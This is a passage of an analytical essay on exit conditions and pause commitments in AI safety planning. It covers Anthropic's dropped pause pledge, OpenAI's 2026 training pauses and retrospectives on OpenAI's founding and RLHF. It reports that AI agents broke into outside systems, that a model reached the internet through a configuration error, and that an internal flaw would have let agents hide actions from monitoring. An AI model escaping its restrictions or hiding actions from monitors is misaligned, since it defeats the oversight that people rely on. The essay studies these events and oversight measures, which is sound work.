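With these stakes, a warning is useful only if it is more than one and a half times as common among harmful campaigns as among beneficial ones. If it appeared in 40% of beneficial campaigns instead of 20%, following the rule would give up 1.8 units of benefit to avoid 1.8 units of harm, for no net gain. Both the 60% for harmful campaigns and the 20% for beneficial ones are guesses, but their ratio is three to one, which leaves some room for error.

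The gain also depends on whether the foundation stops when the warning appears. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, the gain halves and staging is worth 0.45.

### Steps that nobody can undo

The figure of +2.4 assumes that the campaign has had no permanent effect by the time the warning arrives. Suppose instead that all the harm happens at launch, for example because the first press conference ties licensing to one party for good, while the benefits come only if the campaign continues. The same rule now gives:

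(0.36 × 10) − (0.20 × 15) = 3.6 − 3.0 = +0.6

An exit condition that triggers only after all the harm has become permanent is worse than none, because stopping then gives up benefits and prevents nothing. If k is the share of the harm that is already permanent when the warning arrives, the rule is worth 2.4 − 1.8k, which is more than the original +1.5 only when k is below one half.

Planners therefore have to order their steps by how easily they can reverse them rather than by cost. Ten lawyers for a year are expensive, but the foundation can let them go. A press release costs almost nothing but may be impossible to take back, as 80,000 Hours found with earning to give. This is why the invented first stage contains only private work. A cheap public pilot would be a poor test of whether public campaigning splits the parties, because the pilot itself could cause the split.

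The weak regulator does its damage after the law has passed, when the foundation can stop paying campaigners but can't repeal the law. An exit condition for that danger has to take effect before the vote or be part of the law. The bill could require the regulator to pass an independent test of its skills before it grants its first licence. Alternatively, the law could lapse after five years unless the legislature renews it, though it may then lapse even if it is working well.

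Staging also takes time. On the schedule used earlier, the regulator becomes competent after six years. If the private year delays everything else, the regulator is not ready until year seven. If dangerous models arrive between years six and seven, the foundation's caution would have turned a helpful law into a harmful one. The foundation could avoid some of the delay by using the first year for work the campaign needs anyway.

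### Why people carry on with a failing plan

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund in the first round, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. After bad results, the students who had made the first choice themselves gave the failing part more money than those who had inherited it. Staw argued that people invest more to justify their first decision.

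In 1993, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek repeated Staw's experiment, tried several variations on it, and found little sign of escalation. But in a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of research, Sleesman and colleagues found that people do tend to escalate more when they have already invested more, and when they were responsible for the first decision. This is why the decision about the second stage goes to a board member who did not approve the campaign.

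In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared ways of reducing escalation. Setting a minimum target in advance and agreeing to change course if the project missed it helped. Judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out also helped, as did making failure less threatening to them. An exit condition covers the first of these. The foundation would have to provide the rest, for example by telling the campaign's director that a well-reasoned exit will count in her favour.

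An exit condition is also an if-then plan, which links a particular event to a particular response. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen tested such plans in 2007. People who had planned to switch strategies if they received disappointing feedback gave up a failing strategy more readily than people who only had the general goal of using the best strategy.

These experiments measured decisions, which puts them on the third level of the evidence ladder. They didn't measure whether stopping was right, and a losing project sometimes deserves more money. Greitemeyer and colleagues found that groups can also escalate less without any exit condition when members really disagree and one of them plays devil's advocate. The largest difference from AI strategy is that participants in a short experiment have little reason to renegotiate their plan, while a company with competitors and investors has both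 the time and the motive to do so.

### If-then commitments at AI companies

Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form of an exit condition for AI developers: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays its work until they are. The news site Transformer lists Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, among the idea's pioneers.

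Such a commitment is appealing because people can agree to it without agreeing about the danger. Someone who thinks AI will never help build a biological weapon loses nothing by promising to take precautions if it does. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks by September 2024, and sixteen companies had said they would establish similar ones.

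In a commitment to stop if a model reaches capability X, that capability is both the indicator and the threshold, and the company can start again once mitigations Y are in place. When the commitment is voluntary, the company making it usually also decides whether a model has reached X and whether Y is good enough.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with the precautions needed for models of a given capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that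 the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. Because this wording made the requirement only implicit, it already left room for argument.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause, mainly on the grounds that pausing could backfire. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong precautions, the world could end up less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

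An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation as a reason for the change.

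Anthropic's argument requires that competitors would keep going, that they would be less careful than Anthropic, and that Anthropic does enough good at the front of the race to outweigh its contribution to it. People in AI safety have long disputed the last claim. A pause by a leading company might also persuade governments to act, which would count in favour of pausing. No company had made a long pause of this kind, so neither side had evidence from one.

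The argument also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, though that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic itself judged whether its promise had become harmful.

A defender of the new policy, commenting on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that the old theory of change has failed. It depended on companies' commitments turning into regulation, which the defender now considers extremely unlikely, so the new policy relies on transparency instead. The record is more mixed, because GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, although a law can draw on a company's framework without forcing any company to pause.

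A critic in the same discussion replies that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause. In the critic's view, a pause ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea. If the critic is right, the pledge added little, because leaders who want to pause can do so without one.

Other critics worry that dropping a pledge makes later promises less credible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now put no value on any AI company's safety commitments. An exit condition that nobody honours can also backfire through false reassurance, because a regulator or a rival may have relied on it when they could have asked for something firmer.

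Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports with provisions for external review. These give outsiders more to examine but do not specify in advance what would make the company stop.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had a written rule for stopping development and came close to testing it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reached the level it called Critical in any of them, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

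The threshold is fairly specific, but OpenAI had not defined the Critical standard it would have to meet before starting again. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this gap at the time. OpenAI also kept the decisions inside the company. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

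In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale training continued, as did work on Astra that met new security requirements.

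OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

Another pause began on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after making repairs.

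| What OpenAI stopped | Reason for stopping | Had OpenAI published this trigger? | Basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Partly: a Critical capability, but not a break-in | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The same | Partly | New requirements that it wrote during the pause |
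| Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model's access to the internet | No specific rule in the 2025 framework | Repairs after its own tests |

OpenAI had specified in advance one reason for stopping, but no usable standard for resuming. It may still have made good decisions. Two of the triggers were security failures that the 2025 rule on capabilities did not cover, and OpenAI stopped anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. In the same month, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Readers of the two companies' public policies could have predicted only roughly what either would do.

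Without a published standard for resuming, outsiders know only that OpenAI was satisfied, not whether the pause ended because the danger had passed or because pausing had become too expensive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it.

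One of OpenAI's smaller rules is much closer to a complete exit condition. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule has an indicator, a deadline, people who decide and a default of stopping. It is easier to follow than a promise to halt a whole research programme, because a false alarm may delay work by only a few hours.

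Stopping also has to be technically possible. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch.

### Developments since October 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the disclosure, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier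 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also proposed a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Each run would then need a fresh justification, as in a staged commitment. OpenAI was still working on the framework and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

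Although Anthropic had dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

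This supports the critic's view that leaders' wishes matter more than written pledges. It also weakens the claim that a company can't risk slowing down alone, though a six-week delay is much less than an open-ended pause. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The article makes the same complaint about a new rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

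### Making a condition harder to rewrite

Whoever sets an exit condition can usually change it at several points. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause before it had ever paused under it. OpenAI put off setting a standard for resuming until it needed one. A company could also leave its policy unchanged and decide that a dangerous model falls just below the threshold. The foundation's board could do any of these things in month 11.

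Some changes to exit conditions are improvements. A condition written in 2023 reflects what people knew then, and keeping a bad indicator for the sake of consistency would be foolish. Policies can also change quickly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, was the fifth version in under five months. But someone who wants to continue will find new information much more persuasive when it favours continuing.

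The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a way to notice such drift, which is to ask what conditions for pausing AI development people would have set in 2020. One plausible condition is that an AI model shows apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met all its imagined conditions, so companies should pause. The list was written with hindsight, and people may have learned since 2020 that some of these signs are less alarming than they sounded. Still, after a year the foundation could ask whether its staff would, at the start, have considered the present situation a reason to stop. If so, they should have to explain what has changed.

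Planners can also state in advance when they may weaken a commitment. OpenAI has done this for cases where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it confirms the facts, publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions are more informative than an unexplained change of policy, but they still allow a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on some scale and the other developer's rated 3, a drop to 4 would satisfy the last condition, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had meaningfully increased.

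Letting an outside party decide is a stronger remedy, provided that the planners have to wait for its decision. In November OpenAI announced its first group of outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements cover access, disputes and publication. Assessors who can inspect and publish make it harder to hide a broken condition, but to enforce a condition they would also need the power to prevent a run from starting. A legal requirement could provide this power. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.

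Publication alone has some force if false statements are punished. Anthropic first mentioned its delay in the prospectus for its public share offering, among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches, otherwise sceptical, believes something really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Publishing the changes to a policy is also useful. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for most versions of its own policy, but its list of versions shows none for version 3.0, which removed the pledge.

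The foundation could combine these remedies at little expense. It could place the $8.5 million with another foundation, which would release the money only if the condition allows it. It could send the condition to the dissenters it consulted, who would notice if it changed. And it could let the board amend the condition freely until month nine, while people still don't know which side of the threshold they will be on. After that, a waiver might require a unanimous vote and a $200,000 payment to a critic of the campaign for a public assessment of the decision.

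These barriers cause problems when the condition is wrong. Suppose an election in month ten replaces half the legislature, and the foundation loses its sponsors from one party but could easily find others. A rigid rule would end the campaign for a reason unrelated to harm. A single three-month extension, limited to private work, would give the foundation time to look for new sponsors without letting it start the public campaign.

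## Testing the methods against past AI safety decisions

The licensing campaign is invented, so nobody can check whether any of the methods would have improved it. But people in AI safety have made real decisions that critics now call harmful, and three of those decisions left enough of a written record to examine: the founding of OpenAI in 2015, the development of a training method later used in ChatGPT, and the plans for governing AI that many people in the field were following in 2024. A longer list of concerns would have helped only if nobody had thought of the danger. If the decision-makers already knew about the danger and went ahead, they needed a better way to weigh it or a stronger reason to act on it.

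### Why only earlier warnings count

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of becoming president. After his victory, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%. The bias can lead people to misremember their own predictions, decide that the outcome had to happen, or believe that they saw it coming. It is stronger when people have a good story to explain the outcome.

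It is reasonable to use hindsight to decide what to do next, but not to judge an earlier decision by facts that nobody had at the time. After an attack on the head of an AI company, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack "may have been a foreseeable consequence" of raising the alarm before building a broad political coalition. Supporting that claim would require finding someone who had foreseen such an attack.

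A document should therefore count as evidence of foresight only if its author wrote it before the outcome. Even this rule leaves a bias, because people look up the warnings that came true and forget the rest. If critics published 50 warnings about AI projects in one year and five came true, someone who read only those five would think the critics had excellent judgement.

False alarms are harder to find, but a warning from recent campaigning may be one. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that people warned the campaign group ControlAI of "downside risks" and advised it to focus on current issues. He says they were wrong, because the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. A fair count of warnings would include this one, but probably as undecided, because this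 is a campaigner's own account and a backlash could still come.

### The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would share its research. They explained their reasons to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought that many AIs were probably safer than a few. Altman said that anything OpenAI built would be open source and usable by everyone, not just by Google. Levy asked whether this would also help a villain, and Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that many AIs would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check, but nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

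The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quoted this interview and objected to the plan within days of the announcement. He argued that a careful developer would take time to test a powerful AI before running it, but if it published its designs, a careless developer could download them and run them at once. Openness would therefore let the most careless person in the world determine how soon powerful AI is run. Alexander thought OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but could be disastrous if AI goes from harmless to superhuman very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and is difficult to control. He had identified an assumption behind the plan and the consequences of its being false, which is what a good red team would produce.

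Others made similar points. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a blog post from 26 December, compared the plan to publishing designs for nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) considers different kinds of openness separately. Its main conclusions, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) on 4 May, were that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about source code and science could make the race so close that no developer could win it and still take precautions.

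Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's co-founders, accepted the objection to openness in an early message that became public in March 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He agreed that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI, which could then go through a hard takeoff. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as powerful AI got closer. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term because it helped with recruitment, a different reason from those Musk and Altman gave Levy.

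OpenAI foresaw the problem with openness and partly acted on it. Sutskever's plan was staged, though he gave no threshold or date for the change. OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable models, so it has mostly not brought about the danger Alexander described.

The more common complaint today is that OpenAI made the race between developers worse. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible close competitor makes Google's DeepMind more dangerous. But that post describes a rivalry that already existed. In 2015 Alexander had heard that competition was heating up, and thought OpenAI might be a desperate response to it. He treated the race mainly as a cause of OpenAI and paid much less attention to whether OpenAI would speed it up.

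A backfire pre-mortem might have filled this gap. It would have asked the founders to imagine that OpenAI had succeeded but left the world in more danger, and to explain why. "We gave Google a reason to hurry" seems an obvious answer, although it is much easier to think of now. Talking to DeepMind's staff might have worked better, since they could have said how they would respond to a well-funded rival.

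People still disagree about whether the founding did harm, and at the time they disagreed about the case for openness. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander by pointing to the computing resources the first human-level AI would need. If only large organisations have those resources, publishing a design does little to help a careless individual. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people in AI safety disagreed about openness and that many had good reason to fear concentrating control of AI in a few hands. The founding may have made the world safer if Google would otherwise have built similar systems alone a year later.

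### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they then adjust the original model so that its answers score well. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as safety research. He wanted a basic method so that researchers could see where it failed and build better ones from it. OpenAI later used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and then ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

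RLHF's commercial appeal was visible in print before ChatGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon after InstructGPT came out, pointed out that a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) performed as well as a model with 175 billion, and said that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested. However, research on RLHF was about five years old by then.

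What people said earlier is harder to establish. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that he had spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling AI. He remembered Christiano replying that a large effect was unlikely, since commercially minded researchers would otherwise have been working on it already. Habryka said he might be misremembering and suggested going back through their old comments. Those comments would be better evidence than anyone's memory of who predicted what, which is unreliable now that ChatGPT has succeeded.

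Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. He gave several reasons to think that it had done little to speed up dangerous AI:

- Safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing AI, and most are not trying to speed it up.
- Other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially.
- Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.
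- If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total annual investment. An extra $10 billion would be only 2–5% of that, which Christiano could probably accept. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks.

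Their numerical estimates were much closer than their verdicts, and they discovered this only by writing the numbers down. They still disagreed about how much of the effect was due to RLHF and whether a speedup of a few weeks mattered. Christiano thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would do no major harm and could even be good. The AI company Conjecture argued the opposite in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), saying that for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, speeding up public progress is obviously bad, and exceptions need far stronger evidence than people usually offer.

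New evidence did not settle the argument. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was aggressive towards users and seemed to have been trained without RLHF. Habryka took this to show that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Habryka offered to bet that Microsoft could not fix the worst failures without RLHF, though a bet like this would have been even more useful in 2017.

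If Habryka's memory is right, researchers working on RLHF had already heard the objection and thought the effect would be small, so another critic would have told them little. A written estimate of how much sooner their work would bring powerful AI would have helped more, along with an early sign that the estimate was too low. One possible sign was the number of ChatGPT users. In early 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and even Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

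Christiano says the forecast he got most wrong was about the benefit of his work on RLHF. He had expected more advanced safety methods to start working on fairly small models, but was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. A backfire pre-mortem could easily have missed this problem because it covers only harm.

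Later assessments of RLHF are more negative, but they don't settle whether its overall effect was good or bad either. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* describes a "capabilities capture", in which the method's effects on capabilities have become more prominent than its effects on safety. That judgement doesn't address what would have happened without RLHF. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* concedes in its opening lines that someone else would probably have invented RLHF, so its inventors may have made little difference.

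### The governance plans of 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a series of forum posts from early 2026, describes how one researcher understood the field's plan in mid-2024. AI companies would promise to pause if their models became dangerous, which would buy time. Safety researchers would use that time to get useful work out of AI systems that were capable but not too capable, then turn that work into technical and policy solutions. This last step received the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise it.

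*Have we already lost?* says that several parts of the plan went badly. For each part, the table adds the conditions under which that outcome would count as backfire.

| What the plan relied on | Situation in early 2026 | How it could be backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would keep conditional promises to pause | Most promises were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic loosened its own | Governments trusted the promises and put off passing laws |
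| There would be political will for safety rules | The US administration openly opposed AI safety | Safety campaigners provoked the opposition |
| Ambitious technical research might succeed | None of it had paid off in a massive way | It drew researchers away from something better |
| Anthropic was a good place to invest people and effort | It employed most of the field's skilled researchers, weighted by ability | Its mistakes became the whole field's mistakes |

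A red team could have written the left-hand column in 2024. It only needed to notice that a US election was coming that year and ask how the plan would work under a hostile government, without predicting the result. Exit conditions would also have suited the first row. For example, the plan's supporters could have agreed to stop relying on voluntary promises if fewer than three leading companies had committed to pausing by January 2026.

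It is less clear whether anyone foresaw these problems. *Have we already lost?* says that many governance plans failed in ways that reflect poorly on its author's naivety in 2024, but this is a recollection from 2026, which hindsight may have distorted. The best evidence from the time is McLean's interviews, which finished in February 2024 and include complaints that the field was insular and was adding to the race by supporting leading companies. On those points, the problem was that people did not act on the available complaints, and the field became more concentrated in Anthropic.

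The retrospective *Have we already lost?* answers no to the question in its title, and it doesn't conclude that the plan did harm. Its reasons for hope include that Anthropic now competes with OpenAI on model quality, that practical safety techniques have kept working on more capable systems than some people expected, and that the public remains very sceptical of AI. The first reason comes from the same investment in Anthropic that the table lists as a possible mistake.

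Some readers also disputed the history. One thought the plan belonged to researchers around Constellation, an AI safety centre in California, and said others had worked to preserve other plans. Another called the claim about Anthropic's dominance an exaggeration. A third said that working closely with a leading AI company may reliably increase someone's influence without making it easier to predict whether that influence will help or harm. People also disagree about what kind of mistake to look for. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Richard Ngo thinks the field's biggest error was scientific, a failure to recognise that progress comes from developing new concepts.

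### What a direct test would need

These cases can't show whether any of the methods prevents harm. Nobody can compare how OpenAI turned out with and without a backfire pre-mortem, and people still disagree about whether its founding was harmful.

A direct test would randomly assign half of the teams to use the method and half to decide in the usual way. Years later, judges who did not know which teams had used the method would decide which plans had done net harm. If they knew, a judge who likes pre-mortems might judge the plans that had one more leniently. All the judges would have to use the same measure of harm, which the researchers would fix before the test began.

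Suppose that 20% of plans do harm without the method and 10% do harm with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. They also use a 5% significance level, meaning that if the method did nothing, they would wrongly report an effect one time in 20. For harm rates p₁ and p₂, the number of decisions in each group is approximately:

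n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. Filling in the harm rates gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The test needs about 400 decisions, 200 with the method and 200 without it. With only 20 in each group, researchers would expect two harmful plans with the method and four without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

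Even 400 decisions is an optimistic estimate. If teams ignore half of the method's advice, the harm rate might fall only to 15%, and the test would need about 900 decisions in each group. If the judges misclassify one plan in ten, in either direction, they will report harm rates of 26% and 18% instead of 20% and 10%, and the test would need about 420 decisions in each group.

AI safety has too few large decisions for a test of this size. A foundation that made ten decisions a year as large as the licensing campaign would need 40 years to reach 400, and by then the catastrophe it hoped to prevent might have happened. The decisions would not be independent either, since one election or sudden advance in AI could turn dozens of plans from good to harmful at once. Staff trained in backfire pre-mortems would probably start thinking the same way about plans in the comparison group. Judges would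 also have to agree on what counts as harm, and Christiano and Conjecture would probably score a project differently if its main effect were to bring powerful AI forward by a week.

### Forecasts, logs and small trials

A registered harm forecast is a dated prediction that planners file with someone who will not let them change it. It gives the probability of harm, how the harm would happen, an event that would show it happening, a date for checking, and the name of an outsider who will decide whether the event occurred. Planners could have registered one for each of the three historical decisions.

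| Decision | Event to forecast | Date for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI | Most DeepMind researchers say in an anonymous survey that competition with OpenAI has shortened their safety testing | 2020 |
| Developing RLHF | A product trained with RLHF has more than 10 million users, and no product trained without it comes close | 2023 |
| Relying on voluntary promises | Fewer than three leading companies have a policy that would require them to pause | January 2026 |

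None of these events proves net harm, but comparing them with registered forecasts would show who had understood the situation, without relying on memory. Supporters and critics should both register forecasts, and the foundation should publish all of them, including the false alarms. After about 50 forecasts, it could calculate whether people who had done a pre-mortem predicted better than those who hadn't.

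The foundation could also keep a log of changes to its plans. Before using a method, staff would seal a copy of the plan and write down how likely they thought they were to change it. Afterwards they would record what changed, who suggested it, and whether they would probably have made the change without the method. GiveWell's published follow-up to its red-teaming is a good model. Researchers need far fewer cases to study changed decisions than to study harm. If 10% of plans change substantially after an ordinary review and 40% change after a backfire pre-mortem, a randomised trial needs only about 30 plans in each group, though it would not show whether the changes were improvements.

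Small grants make a trial like this practical. A fund that makes 100 grants a year could toss a coin for each application and hold a one-hour backfire pre-mortem on heads. Two years later, an assessor who didn't know which grants had a pre-mortem could look for specific harms, such as a damaged relationship with a government department. But small grants probably do serious harm less often than large campaigns, which makes any improvement harder to detect. A method that works on a $20,000 grant also may not work on a $10 million campaign whose director wants it to go ahead.

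A fund could also learn something about what would have happened without its grants, the part of backfire it can't observe directly. If it has 60 applications that it considers about equally good and money for 30, it can choose by lottery and follow all 60. By checking whether the rejected projects find money elsewhere, or whether another group does the same work better, the fund could estimate how often its grants in that area make no difference or displace something better.

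Researchers could test whether a method helps people recognise harm by using programmes from other fields, where randomised trials have measured whether some programmes helped or harmed. They could collect several dozen such programmes in health, education and crime prevention, including a good number that did harm. They would remove the names and results and give the descriptions to teams that either do a backfire pre-mortem or discuss the programme as they normally would. Each team would estimate the probability that the programme did harm, and the researchers could check the estimate against the trial result the same day. They would have to leave out Scared Straight and any other programme that participants might recognise, because people who know an outcome find it very hard to set that knowledge aside.
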